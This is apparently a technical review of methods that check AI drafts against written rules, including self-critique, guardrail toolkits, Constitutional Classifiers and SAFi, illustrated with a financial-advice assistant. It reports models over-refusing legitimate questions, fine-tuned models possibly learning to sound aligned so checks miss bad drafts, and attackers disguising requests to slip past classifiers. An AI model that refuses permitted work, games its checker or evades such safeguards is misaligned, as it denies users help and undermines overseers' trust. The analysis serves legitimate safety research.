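Bell and colleagues chose strange principles for these tests because they wanted ones that the models had not learned in training. The principles include using gentle humour, offering a postcolonial critique and considering the consequences for seven generations. In one test, a parent has decided to pay a child a weekly allowance for doing chores. Mistral's draft offers sensible tips, but Mistral's own check gives it a 1 for not mentioning American history. The revision suggests using the Great Depression or the Underground Railroad to illustrate the value of teamwork. Most parents would probably prefer the draft, although the revision follows the constitution more closely.

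Many of the principles require the model to add something. It can easily notice that an answer lacks a joke, for example, and add one. Enforcing the Fiduciary's ban on personal advice would require the model to recognise that a helpful figure is the problem and remove it. Reflect's results are therefore better evidence for rules that require content than for rules that forbid it.

To check the judge, Bell and colleagues had 50 people rate answers on the same scale. When they reduced the ratings to "violation" or "no violation", the judge agreed with people 81% of the time under one constitution and 89% under the other. People agreed with each other 80% and 85% of the time. These figures are only partly reassuring because violations are rare. If people found violations in 10% of cases, a judge that never reported one would agree with them 90% of the time. Bell and colleagues suspect that the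 judge favours answers that name each principle, which a revision written in response to a list of principles is likely to do.

The check did little to reduce factual accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.8%, but it fell just as far when the model had the constitution in its prompt but no check. On school maths problems, accuracy stayed at about 95%.

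In another test, Bell and colleagues replaced the harmlessness principle with a harmfulness principle. The answers became more combative but still averaged 4.68 out of 5 for harmlessness, and the model refused 12% of the requests. This is good for safety, but it suggests that a model's trained values affect how it applies a constitution. A model trained to be helpful may likewise be less likely to flag a useful price range as a violation.

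### When revision makes answers worse

Self-Refine, an older method, revises more freely. Madaan and colleagues proposed it in 2023 to improve a model's output on tasks such as dialogue and maths, without a constitution. The model drafts, gives itself feedback and revises, repeating these steps until it meets a stopping condition. When Bell and colleagues tried it unchanged, the feedback sometimes addressed familiar goals such as helpfulness instead of their constitution. They rewrote its prompts to go through the constitution principle by principle and compared this version with Reflect, using GPT-4.1-mini. The second constitution in this comparison covered only honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the model already followed well.

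| Method | Tokens, 12 unusual principles | Violation rate | Tokens, 3 familiar principles | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution in prompt only | 742 | 7.7% | 159 | 0.27% |
| Reflect | 3,717 | 3.5% | 591 | 0.20% |
| Adapted Self-Refine, one cycle | 7,277 | 1.8% | 4,502 | 0.60% |
| Adapted Self-Refine, full | 20,744 | 1.4% | 9,267 | 0.53% |

With the unusual principles, Reflect's violation rate was about two and a half times that of the full Self-Refine loop, though the *Reflect* paper calls the two rates comparable. The full loop achieved its lower rate by using 28 times as many tokens as a plain answer, while Reflect used five times as many.

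With the familiar principles, adapted Self-Refine roughly doubled the violation rate. A model that has to find problems in a good answer may invent some and damage the answer while fixing them. The evidence for this is slight, however, because the percentages exactly match 4, 3, 9 and 8 violations in 1,500 judgements (500 prompts times three principles), and a difference between 4 and 9 could easily be chance.

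Reflect also revises some drafts unnecessarily, because the model's evaluation of its own work tends to report violations that the judge doesn't find.

Bell and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 answers revised by Reflect, and the new model averaged 4.60 on the 12 principles without seeing them in its prompt. But when they used fine-tuned models inside Reflect, the final answers could be worse than those from the ordinary model. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that the fine-tuned models had learned to sound aligned, for example by mentioning principles by name, so the check missed bad drafts. They publish no figures for this and don't claim to know the cause.

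If the explanation is right, it also applies to systems with a separate checker. Any generator that learns from approved answers may learn which features get an answer approved, as well as how to follow the rules. SAFi's Intellect doesn't change its weights, which limits this risk, but its coaching notes push it towards whatever the Conscience scores highly.

### Reflect-Reasoning

Reflect is limited by the model's untrained ability to criticise itself. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, many of the same researchers trained models to criticise themselves better and still let the operator supply the principles at the time of use. A trained model writes everything in one generation: a draft, a short assessment, a decision to keep or revise the draft and, if it revises, a critique and a new answer.

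The training has two phases, and the first teaches the format. The model in training writes a draft under 8 to 15 principles, sampled from a pool of 125, and GPT-4.1 supplies the assessment, the critique and the revision. The model then learns to imitate the complete record. Bell and colleagues removed many of the examples that ended in "keep", so that two thirds of the remaining examples ended in a revision.

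The second phase uses reinforcement learning to improve the content. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A judge compares the revision with the draft, and the model gains reward if the revision is better. This reward alone would encourage the model to write bad drafts that are easy to improve, so the judge also compares each draft with one from the untrained model. The model gets a bonus for winning both comparisons and loses reward if its response is too long.

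Bell and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 16 principles left out of training. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which of two answers followed the principles better, and ties counted as half a win. The trained models won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with the same models given the principles in a prompt, and 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons with a prompted version of Reflect. They won 57.2% to 80.2% against prompted Reflect on principles and prompts from finance, a field absent from the training.

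The model can also improve without a stronger judge. In one run, Bell and colleagues trained Tulu with the untrained Tulu model as the judge. The result beat prompted Reflect 79.7% of the time, compared with 64.4% after the first phase alone and 86.9% with the stronger judge.

They also trained Olmo-3-7B with their own version of Constitutional AI. Reflect-Reasoning won 77.1% of comparisons with that model when both had the new principles in their prompts. In finance, the figure was 59.0%. The comparison favours Reflect-Reasoning because Constitutional AI teaches a fixed set of principles and the test used different ones. It still shows that training a model on one constitution prepares it poorly for an operator who wants to supply another.

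### Better revisions or more of them

The trained models revised 96.7% of their drafts on average, while prompted Reflect revised 57.2%. Qwen-3.8-27B revised every draft after training, so its decision to keep or revise no longer distinguished good drafts from bad ones.

To test whether the revisions themselves had improved, Bell and colleagues looked only at prompts where both methods revised. Tulu still won 82.9% of the time, Mistral 76.9% and Qwen 64.6%. The two Olmo models won 55.0% and 58.6% of the time, which may be no better than chance. Much of their overall advantage seems to come from revising more often.

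Longer answers are another possible explanation. The trained models' final answers were about twice as long as those from prompted Reflect, and judges can favor longer answers. When both methods revised and the trained model's answer was no longer than prompted Reflect's, Tulu and Mistral still won about three quarters of the time, but Olmo-3-7B won only 45.2%. Qwen and the larger Olmo model had too few such cases for a comparison.

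The extra writing also affects the cost. Reflect-Reasoning used fewer tokens per prompt than prompted Reflect, averaging 2,148 compared with 3,487, because a single generation doesn't have to reread the constitution and the draft at every step. But the trained models wrote 1,424 of those tokens, compared with 805 for prompted Reflect and 238 for a plain answer. If writing a token costs more than about 3.2 times as much as reading one, as it does with many commercial providers, Reflect-Reasoning is more expensive than prompted Reflect. Users would also wait longer than they would expect from the total token count, since models write tokens one at a time.

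### Whether people agree with the judge

Bell and colleagues asked 162 people to make some of the same comparisons. The majority preferred Reflect-Reasoning in 85.3% of comparisons across the unseen principles, finance and medicine, while the LLM judge chose it in 91.3%, so the judge's figure seems somewhat high.

The combined figures hide the judge's poor agreement with people on comparisons with prompted Reflect. The judge matched the human majority at least 89% of the time when the alternative to Reflect-Reasoning was a plain prompted answer, but only 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the subject, when the alternative was prompted Reflect. Two judges who picked at random, with a lean towards Reflect-Reasoning, would agree about that often. Each group contained only 15 to 28 comparisons, so the percentages are rough, but they are a reason to trust the direction of the result more than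 the exact win rates. In finance, individual people chose Reflect-Reasoning over prompted Reflect 56.9% of the time, with a margin of error of 10 points.

The results for violation rates were similar. On the unseen principles, every trained model's violation rate was 1.3 to 8.2 percentage points lower than that of the same model with only a prompt. In finance, the reduction was statistically clear for only two of the five models. However, trained models were more helpful when they refused, offering an alternative based on the principles in 91% of refusals, compared with 73% for prompted Reflect.

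Reflect-Reasoning training can make a model decline questions it should answer, which matters to operators who want to avoid false blocks. Bell and colleagues used BBQ, a test of social bias in which half the questions include enough information to answer and the correct answer to the other half is "unknown". They gave the models a constitution against stereotyping, which also told them to answer "unknown" when the text didn't settle the question. With those instructions, the model correctly answered 48.8% of the answerable questions before training but only 5.4% afterward, because it said "unknown" far too often. A Fiduciary with the same habit might refuse to explain mortgages to users who mention their salary.

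### Answer-Then-Check

Other researchers have trained models to check drafts specifically for safety. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, start from the observation that an attacker can disguise a harmful request, for instance as part of a story, but the answer usually looks harmful. Similarly, the house-price question seems ordinary, and the violation only becomes obvious once the draft names a figure.

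In Answer-Then-Check, the model first summarises its intended answer in one to five sentences. It then checks that summary against safety policies and writes either a full answer or a refusal, which is all the user sees.

Cao and colleagues built a set of about 80,000 examples to teach the format. Most models refuse to draft harmful answers, so an "uncensored" model, trained without examples of refusal, wrote them. Another model explained which policy each draft broke. Training on 500 of the examples worked almost as well as training on the full set.

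They tested the method on harmful requests, both plain and disguised by seven kinds of attack. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe responses 50% of the time without protection and 78% with Llama Guard, a separate filter. It reached 90% after training on the examples and 99% after further reinforcement learning. Llama Guard scored these results and had also supplied the reward for the reinforcement learning, which could have inflated the last figure. But two other evaluators put it at 98% and nearly 100%.

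The trained models were also slightly better at answering harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, scoring 95% after the first round of training, up from 93%. But Llama's average on tests of maths, coding and general knowledge fell from 61.9% to 59.8%, and to 57.6% after reinforcement learning. On maths problems, the extra steps made a similar model, Qwen2.5-7B, about a third slower.

To avoid that delay, Cao and colleagues trained a version that skips the check on ordinary questions. This makes sense when the danger comes from attackers, but it would work badly for the Fiduciary. The person asking about a house isn't an attacker, so the model would probably skip the check on the kind of question that leads to personal advice.

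A less obvious weakness of Answer-Then-Check is that the model checks a summary and then writes the full answer. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) defines safety by a function $V(S, x, y)$, which equals 1 if the final answer $y$ to prompt $x$ complies with the specifications $S$ and 0 otherwise. In Answer-Then-Check, the model does its analysis before $y$ exists. A summary such as "explain how lenders assess affordability" could pass, and the full answer could then include a price range as an illustration. The test results suggest this is rare with plainly harmful content, but it seems more likely with rules that a single sentence can break.

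OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a closely related method, trains models to reason about safety policies before they respond. In a smaller test with two kinds of attack, Cao and colleagues' version of it gave safe responses 90% of the time, compared with 93% for Answer-Then-Check before reinforcement learning. The two approaches can overlap. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) includes a template that has a model analyse its proposed answer for compliance, correctness and helpfulness, citing the relevant policy, before giving it.

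### How these methods compare with SAFi

| Method | What judges the draft | When | What it leaves on record | What an operator can change without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | A model, one principle at a time | During training | Nothing about live answers | Only the prompt |
| Reflect | The generator, in a second call | Before release | A score for each principle, and a critique if it revises | Principles, threshold and model |
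| Reflect-Reasoning | The generator, in the same generation | Before release | Draft, reasons, decision and critique | Principles |
| Answer-Then-Check | The generator, in the same generation | Before it writes the full answer | Summary and safety analysis | Only the prompt |
| SAFi, June 2026 | A second model | Before release | Scores, and a running average | Values, weights, threshold and either model |

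SAFi's benchmark left open whether the checker has to be a second model. In Reflect, a second call to the same model cut GPT-4.1-mini's violations by more than half. SAFi could probably get much of its benefit from one model, at least for rules that are easy to recognise.

A model may rate its own writing too highly, and a second model is more likely to notice when the generator has misread a rule. But a separate checker is not always better: Llama Guard stopped fewer attacks than the models that checked themselves. Cao and colleagues note that disguised prompts can also get past filters.

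Another drawback of Reflect-Reasoning and Answer-Then-Check is that the model writes and judges the draft in the same context window, so whatever led it to write a bad draft is still there when it judges the draft. Reflect could leave earlier messages out of the scoring call, but its published prompt includes them.

Reflect and SAFi also leave the final decision to code. If the lowest score is 2, Reflect always asks for a revision. In Reflect-Reasoning, the model decides, and code has no scores to compare with a threshold. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no explicit way to prioritize one principle over another at the time of use. An operator could write in the prompt that the ban on personal advice comes first, but couldn't enforce it as a hard gate.

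Reflect-Reasoning's records are easier to learn from than SAFi's scores, because a critique describes the problem. But the explanation may be wrong, since a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer. SAFi keeps a running average across answers, which none of the self-critique methods does.

The methods also differ in how easily an operator can fix a bad judge. Suppose a bank finds that its assistant keeps approving price ranges. With SAFi, it can replace the Conscience and keep the Intellect. Reflect uses one model throughout, but scoring is a separate call, which a developer could send to a different model with a small code change. With Reflect-Reasoning, the bank could try rewording the principle, but if that failed, it would have to retrain or replace the model that also writes its answers.

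## Rule-based filters and trained classifiers

Self-critique and SAFi's Conscience both need a language model to evaluate a draft against written values. A filter usually takes less computation. It may be a few lines of code that look for certain words, a script for how a conversation can go, or a small model trained on examples to recognise one kind of content.

Three of the Fiduciary's rules in the *SAFi* preprint illustrate the limits of each kind of filter. The first requires the disclaimer, the second forbids recommending an investment product by name, and the third forbids personalised advice.

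### Matching text

The disclaimer is easy to check with code, which standardizes the draft's capitalization and spacing, then searches for the required sentence. If the sentence is missing, the code can reject the draft or, better, add it. This always works if the required wording never varies. But it doesn't make the rest of the draft consistent with the disclaimer, so "You can afford $265,000. This is not financial advice" would pass.

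To enforce the rule on products, an operator can load a list of fund names and ticker symbols. The list will miss new funds, nicknames and misspellings. It will also block acceptable drafts, since a careless search for the company Target would stop a draft that advises setting a savings target. The rule forbids recommending a product, but a draft can name one for other reasons. It might warn against relying on one company by mentioning Enron, whose employees lost much of their retirement savings when its shares collapsed. Code can enforce a ban on all product names much better, but the Fiduciary would then lose the Enron example.

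Text matching can't reliably identify personal advice. A pattern that blocks any dollar figure above $100,000 would catch the house-price range, but it would also block a draft explaining that federal insurance covers US bank deposits up to $250,000, and it would miss "about three and a half times your salary". The rule is about what a figure means for this user, and the same figure can be advice in one answer and general information in another.

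Code that looks only for narrow patterns rarely blocks legitimate actions. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a security system for AI agents, tested 50 legitimate actions, such as editing files and sending emails. The rules written in code blocked none. A classifier trained to spot malicious instructions in text blocked 14 when the system applied it to every type of action, each time with a confidence score of 1.00. With only 50 actions tested, the code's true rate of mistaken blocks could still be as high as about 7%, and the test doesn't show how many bad actions the code would miss.

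The bigger limitation is that few written rules translate into code. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that programmers write in plain language for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. By the strict standard of its human reviewers, only 4.4% of the rules had a matching control built into the tool. That figure is for one product, and a programmer could write code to enforce some of the remaining rules. But security rules for software should be easier to turn into code than a value such as "prudence".

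### Programmable dialogue rules

In *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues at NVIDIA describe a toolkit that sits between the user and the model and steers the conversation. The developer writes rules in Colang, a small language. For the Fiduciary, she might list a few example questions under the label "ask for personal advice", then write a flow in which the assistant responds with general education.

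When the house-price question arrives, the software goes through three steps:

1. It finds the developer's most similar examples and puts them in a prompt, and a language model uses them to write a short label for the question.
2. If the label matches a flow, code takes the next step from that flow. If not, the model proposes a next step.
3. The model writes a reply that carries out the step.

The code follows the flow exactly, but a model chooses the label. If the model labels the question "ask about mortgages", the flow for personal advice never starts. Good examples help, and Rebedea and colleagues found that a label needs at least three to work well.

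These flows respond to the user's question, so they can't catch a bad draft written in response to an ordinary question. NeMo Guardrails offers an output check for such drafts, which asks a language model whether the reply is legal, ethical and harmless before the user sees it. Developers can substitute a fixed message if the answer is no, and they can also write their own checks in Python. A NeMo application that used a second model to check drafts for personal advice would be close to SAFi's 2025 Will.

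Rebedea and colleagues tested the checks with gpt-3.5-turbo, using prompts that people had rated as highly harmful and an equal number of helpful ones. The model alone refused 93% of the harmful prompts. With a check on both the question and the reply, the system refused close to 99% of them, but it also blocked 2% of the helpful ones. These results are three years old and come from obviously harmful prompts, so they don't indicate how well the checks would handle a price range.

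Another check uses a model to judge whether a reference text supports a reply. It could catch a Health Navigator draft that follows SAFi's rules but is false. In the 2023 test, the models classified about 80% of replies correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

These steps and checks can require six model calls for one answer. *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (2024) warns that the toolkit had no way to control the cost of a request. Rebedea and colleagues, who developed the toolkit, advise against relying on it alone for safety.

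The SAFi preprint contrasts SAFi with "static rule-based systems" like NeMo Guardrails, and claims that the Spirit's memory is SAFi's main advance over them. NeMo Guardrails has no equivalent of the Spirit, but it relies on a model more than "rule-based" suggests.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories. It usually produces a score, which code compares with a threshold. The most familiar classifiers are moderation services such as OpenAI's, which checks text against the company's usage policy, according to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024). Llama Guard, which developers can run themselves, began as a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to output either "safe" or "unsafe". *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Llama Guard only classifies text and doesn't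 enforce anything.

A service that looks only for harms such as violence or hate speech would pass the house-price range. Later versions of Llama Guard might flag it, because they have a category for specialised financial, medical and legal advice, but that category isn't written to match the Fiduciary's own rules. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that some, including the ShieldGemma series, wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that four dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, which wrongly flagged 33% of harmless items on average. But the guards could miss more when the harm fell outside what they were built to cover, and an operator's own rules usually fall outside it.

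Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from written rules, which makes them more relevant to the Fiduciary. Anthropic wrote a constitution describing what its assistant may help with, such as college chemistry homework, and what it may not, such as making the most dangerous chemical weapons. A language model then generated example conversations of both kinds, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on them. Constitutional AI uses written principles to train the assistant itself, while Constitutional Classifiers use them to train a separate checker.

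*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a public classifier built in a similar way, uses a long constitution, with 46 files divided into 2,940 subcategories. Each file on a harm also describes similar legitimate uses, because a classifier trained only on clear cases wouldn't learn the boundary between the two.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they also increased the compute needed to produce an answer by 23.7% and led the assistant to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000.

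### The newer Constitutional Classifiers

The first version judged questions and answers separately. People Anthropic paid to attack it found ways to make each look harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. The Fiduciary's check would also need to read both, since "around $265,000" is personal advice only if the user has asked what she can afford.

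Reading the whole exchange raised the cost by half, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for ways to avoid doing it every time. Their final system works as follows:

1. As the assistant writes, a *linear probe* takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes anyway while processing text. The result is a harm score for each token.
2. Code keeps a moving average of the scores, so that one odd token doesn't raise an alarm.
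3. If the average passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this job. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic.
4. Code combines the two scores and blocks the answer if the result is too high:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

This is a weighted average, like SAFi's. But both scores measure the same thing, so it avoids SAFi's main problem, which is that a good score on one value can make up for a violation of another.

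Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. High-risk vulnerabilities are attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Queries refused in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
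| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in compute. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the earliest design's rate, attackers would be expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so even without any improvement they would find one or none about 12% of the time.

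Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the separate classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.073% in the newer comparison, so the new design accounts for only part of that drop. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored real conversations, and it includes any attacks among them, so the rate of false blocks may be lower.

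Cunningham and colleagues also tested which classifiers work best together. Adding the probe to the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than adding a smaller external classifier did, because the probe's errors overlapped less with Haiku's. This supports the argument for a checker that differs from the generator, but the probe reads the generator's own activations, so the benefit came from examining the answer in a different way rather than from being separate from the model that wrote it.

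Another advantage is that the user can read the answer as the model writes it, whereas SAFi holds back the whole draft. But the system can't take back words it has already shown. This matters more for a price range, which takes only a few tokens, than for a long set of dangerous instructions.

### Whether a classifier could enforce the ban on advice

An operator could use the same method for the Fiduciary. The operator would have a model generate thousands of financial conversations, some that explain how lenders think and some that tell a particular user what to do, and then train a classifier to separate them. The classifier would probably work far better than matching text.

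It would be unlikely to reach a false-block rate of 0.05%. Those classifiers look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which ordinary conversations almost never touch on, but many of the Fiduciary's users want to know what to do with their money. Guard models that cover a wider range of harms block more harmless text. Different versions of *PGuard* (2026) blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless text questions on average, and 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless answers.

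Anthropic met the same difficulty in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If they flag a request, the system may pass it to a less capable model instead of refusing. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expected this in fewer than 5% of sessions, but users soon complained about false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that its author triggered the switch by asking "What is protein?"

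Classifiers can improve quickly once their developer knows where they fail. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut the biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's own tests. In September, Anthropic still expected the classifiers on Fable 5.1 to block some harmless uses, because it had chosen a wide safety margin. A bank would also have to decide how wide to make its safety margin, with much less traffic to learn from.

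A classifier also gives little explanation, and a bank that has to justify a blocked answer to a customer or regulator would want more than a label. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), a small model trained to output only a label matched the accuracy of a much larger guard that writes out its reasoning first. Na suggests that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to improve accuracy, so the result may not extend to a rule as subtle as the ban on advice. The small model also reads at most 512 tokens, too few for a long conversation.

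### What "deterministic" covers in SAFi

Amaya calls the June 2026 Will "deterministic" and stresses that it is "pure Python with zero LLM calls". A deterministic process always gives the same output for the same input. The claim holds fully for the Will's checks on form. For example, a draft without the disclaimer always fails, no matter who is asking.

The Will's other decisions depend on the Conscience's scores. Comparing a score with a threshold is deterministic, but the score comes from a language model, which may score the same draft differently between runs. Suppose the operator has made client's best interest a hard gate, and the Conscience gives the house-price draft −1.0 on that value eight times out of ten and −0.9 the other two. If it gives 1 on every other value, the gate refuses the draft eight times, and twice the draft scores 0.62 overall and goes to the user, even though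 the code works correctly all ten times.

The scores may also be coarser than they look. When *ConformalGuard* (2026) had language models score emails for signs of phishing, Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. If the Conscience scores in steps of 0.2, moving the hard gate from −1.0 to −0.9 changes nothing, but moving it to −0.8 also catches every draft scored −0.8.

Sometimes there may be no score. *GMP* (2026), a test of content moderation, found that gpt-oss-20b failed to give a usable answer on more than 90% of items, often returning nothing, apparently because the content it was supposed to judge triggered its safety training. Amaya used the same model as the Conscience in his 2025 benchmark setup. Questions about mortgages are unlikely to trigger this, but the code still needs a rule for missing scores. If it treated them as zeros, a draft with no scores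 would get exactly 0.5 on a linear scale and pass the default threshold.

An operator could make the Conscience more repeatable by fixing the model version and removing the randomness from its output, but a slightly reworded draft might still get a different score. Repeatability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a filter with a fund missing from its list makes the same mistake every time.

Because the Will is deterministic code, auditors can apply the weights and threshold to the logged scores and confirm that it followed the policy. With the 2025 Will, they had only a model's verdict and its explanation. They still have to read the drafts to confirm that the scores were right.

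### Why fixed values can still be misapplied

Amaya's claim that read-only values make social engineering "structurally impossible" has a similar problem, because the Conscience still has to interpret those values. A user who writes that she only wants "an illustration, not advice" may affect how the model applies a rule without changing the rule.

Tests by Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence on this. Their attackers couldn't edit the constitution or the classifiers either, but they found 21 high-risk vulnerabilities across the four designs by changing how the content looked to the classifier.

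Hiding the user's message from the Conscience is a doubtful remedy, since the newer classifiers became harder to fool by reading questions and answers together. A classifier that can only output a score may be a reasonable compromise, because it reads the message without having to follow instructions in it. Amaya's claim is nearly true for text matching. Nothing a user writes can change the rule in a search for the disclaimer, although a user may be able to get a fund's name past a list by having the model spell it differently.

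### Filters, self-critique and a separate conscience

The table splits filters into two columns because matching text and classifying it have different strengths.

| | Text matching | Trained classifier | Self-critique | Separate conscience (SAFi, June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Exact words and patterns | Categories covered by its training examples | Any principle an operator can write | Any value an operator can write, with weights and hard gates |
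| Same verdict on the same draft | Always | Nearly always, until retraining | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed for scores; guaranteed once the scores are fixed |
| Added cost | Almost none | About 1% for Anthropic's latest; more for a separate guard model | About five times the tokens of a plain answer in Reflect's main test | One extra model call, or three with a rewrite |
| Explanation | The text that matched | A label or score | A written critique | A score for each value |
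| Changing the values | Edit the list or code | Retrain the classifier | Edit the constitution | Edit the values, rubrics or weights |
| Typical failure | Misses rewording and blocks innocent mentions | Misses harms outside its training and blocks harmless questions near a forbidden topic | Repeats the generator's misreading, or damages a good draft | Misreads a value, or lets good scores outweigh a violation |

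An operator can combine these methods. For the Fiduciary, code could add the disclaimer to every answer. A list could flag product names, and the Conscience could check whether a flagged draft recommends the product or only mentions it. The Conscience would also enforce the ban on personal advice, at least until the operator had collected enough examples to train a classifier.

Anthropic's two-stage design also suggests a way to run SAFi's Conscience less often. The Conscience now evaluates every draft that passes the code checks, even "You're welcome". A small classifier could screen these drafts first and send on only the doubtful ones. In Cunningham and colleagues' version with two external classifiers, about 10% of traffic went to the larger one. If the Fiduciary's traffic divided the same way, nine in ten users would no longer have to wait for the Conscience. The first classifier could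 raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a flagged draft would only go to the Conscience for a closer check. Its misses would be more serious. If it misclassified a price range as general education, the draft would reach the user without a score.

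## Other architectures with a separate moral component

The idea of putting a moral check between a machine's decision and its action is older than language models. In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an *ethical governor* for armed robots. When the robot's control software proposed an attack, the governor checked the proposal against constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It let the robot fire only if no constraint forbade the attack and at least one obligation required it. Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor in simulation and later adapted it for a robot that steps in when problems arise between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver.

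The computer scientist Noel Sharkey objected that robots couldn't reliably tell civilians from soldiers, so a rule against attacking civilians would do little good. A ban on personal advice would also do little good if the checker couldn't recognise such advice.

Four newer designs apply the idea to language models and agents. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) presents GRACE, which determines which kinds of action are allowed before the agent proposes one. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) presents the Superego agent, which reviews another agent's plans against rules the user has picked. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes Cognitive Core, which checks the steps of an argument as well as its conclusion. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving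 Systems* includes a runtime called Antaḥkaraṇa.

| Design | What it separates | When the check acts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Moral reasoning, pursuit of the task, and enforcement | Before the proposal and again after it | A worked example and two proof-of-concept programs |
| Superego agent | Planning and review of the plan | After the plan, before the agent carries it out | Two public benchmarks, with the universal rules only |
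| Cognitive Core | Nine kinds of reasoning step, one of which decides whether a person must review the case | During the reasoning and before the result takes effect | 11 cases |
| Antaḥkaraṇa | Proposing an action and permitting it | After the proposal, before the action | The developer's own tests, including 432 attacks |

### Settling what is allowed before the draft

Jahn and colleagues argue that most agents mix their goals and their moral limits together in one opaque decision process, so nobody can inspect or challenge the limits separately. GRACE divides the process into three modules. The moral module reads the situation and lists the permitted kinds of action, such as "protect private data". The decision-making module, which can be almost any AI agent, proposes the specific action that best serves its task within that list. The guard then checks that the proposal really is of a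 permitted kind. If it isn't, the guard blocks it and can ask for another. In symbols:

$$\Phi = \text{Moral}(o), \qquad a' = \text{Decide}(\Phi, o), \qquad a = \text{Guard}(a', \Phi, o)$$

Here $o$ is what the system observes, $\Phi$ is the set of permitted kinds of action, $a'$ is the proposal and $a$ is the action the system takes.

The moral module reasons from *defaults*, rules that make a certain fact a reason for a certain kind of action. Some defaults have priority over others. Jahn and colleagues adapted this approach from the philosopher John Horty and illustrate it with an invented AI therapist that starts with two defaults. If information is private, the therapist should protect it. If the patient expresses a wish, the therapist should follow it. The default about wishes has priority.

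A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the privacy default applies. He hasn't asked for anything, so the default about wishes doesn't. The moral module permits only actions that protect his location. The therapist can't send help without revealing his location, so it does nothing, and the guard approves because his location stays private.

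A *moral advisor*, which might be a person, a committee or a body of rules, now objects that the therapist should have reported the danger because it was foreseeable. The moral module has no default about foreseeable harm, so it adds one and ranks it above every default that applied in the criticised case. Privacy was the only default that applied, so reporting now takes priority over it.

The patient's next message is the same, except that he also asks the therapist not to intervene. All three defaults apply. The default to report overrides the one to protect privacy, but nobody has ranked reporting against following the patient's wishes, so the moral module permits both options and leaves the choice to the decision-making module. If that module decides to phone for help, the guard checks the call and might block it if it isn't to an emergency number.

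The example makes the reasoning easy to follow, but it also exposes problems. The correction comes only after a patient has gone without help, much like a post-release audit. The privacy default doesn't fully explain the failure either, since it would have allowed a reply with a crisis line number. When the two remaining reasons conflict, the module that pursues the task decides whether to respect a suicidal patient's wish, even though GRACE is meant to keep such moral questions separate from the task. Referring unranked conflicts to a person would be safer.

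A subtler problem is that the privacy default stops applying entirely once reporting defeats it. An action needs to fit only one of the permitted kinds to be allowed. If the therapist respected the patient's wish but told his employer where he was, the guard could let the message through, because telling an employer isn't necessarily intervening. The formal rules would need to restore the privacy default whenever the therapist decides not to report.

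### Reasons that defeat each other

GRACE resolves conflicts by giving some defaults priority over others, whereas SAFi averages weighted scores. Suppose the Fiduciary had a default in favour of answering the user's question and a higher-priority default against giving figures based on the user's own finances. The house-price draft would fail in GRACE, however prudent, transparent and objective it was. In SAFi's average, high scores on those three values can make up for the violation.

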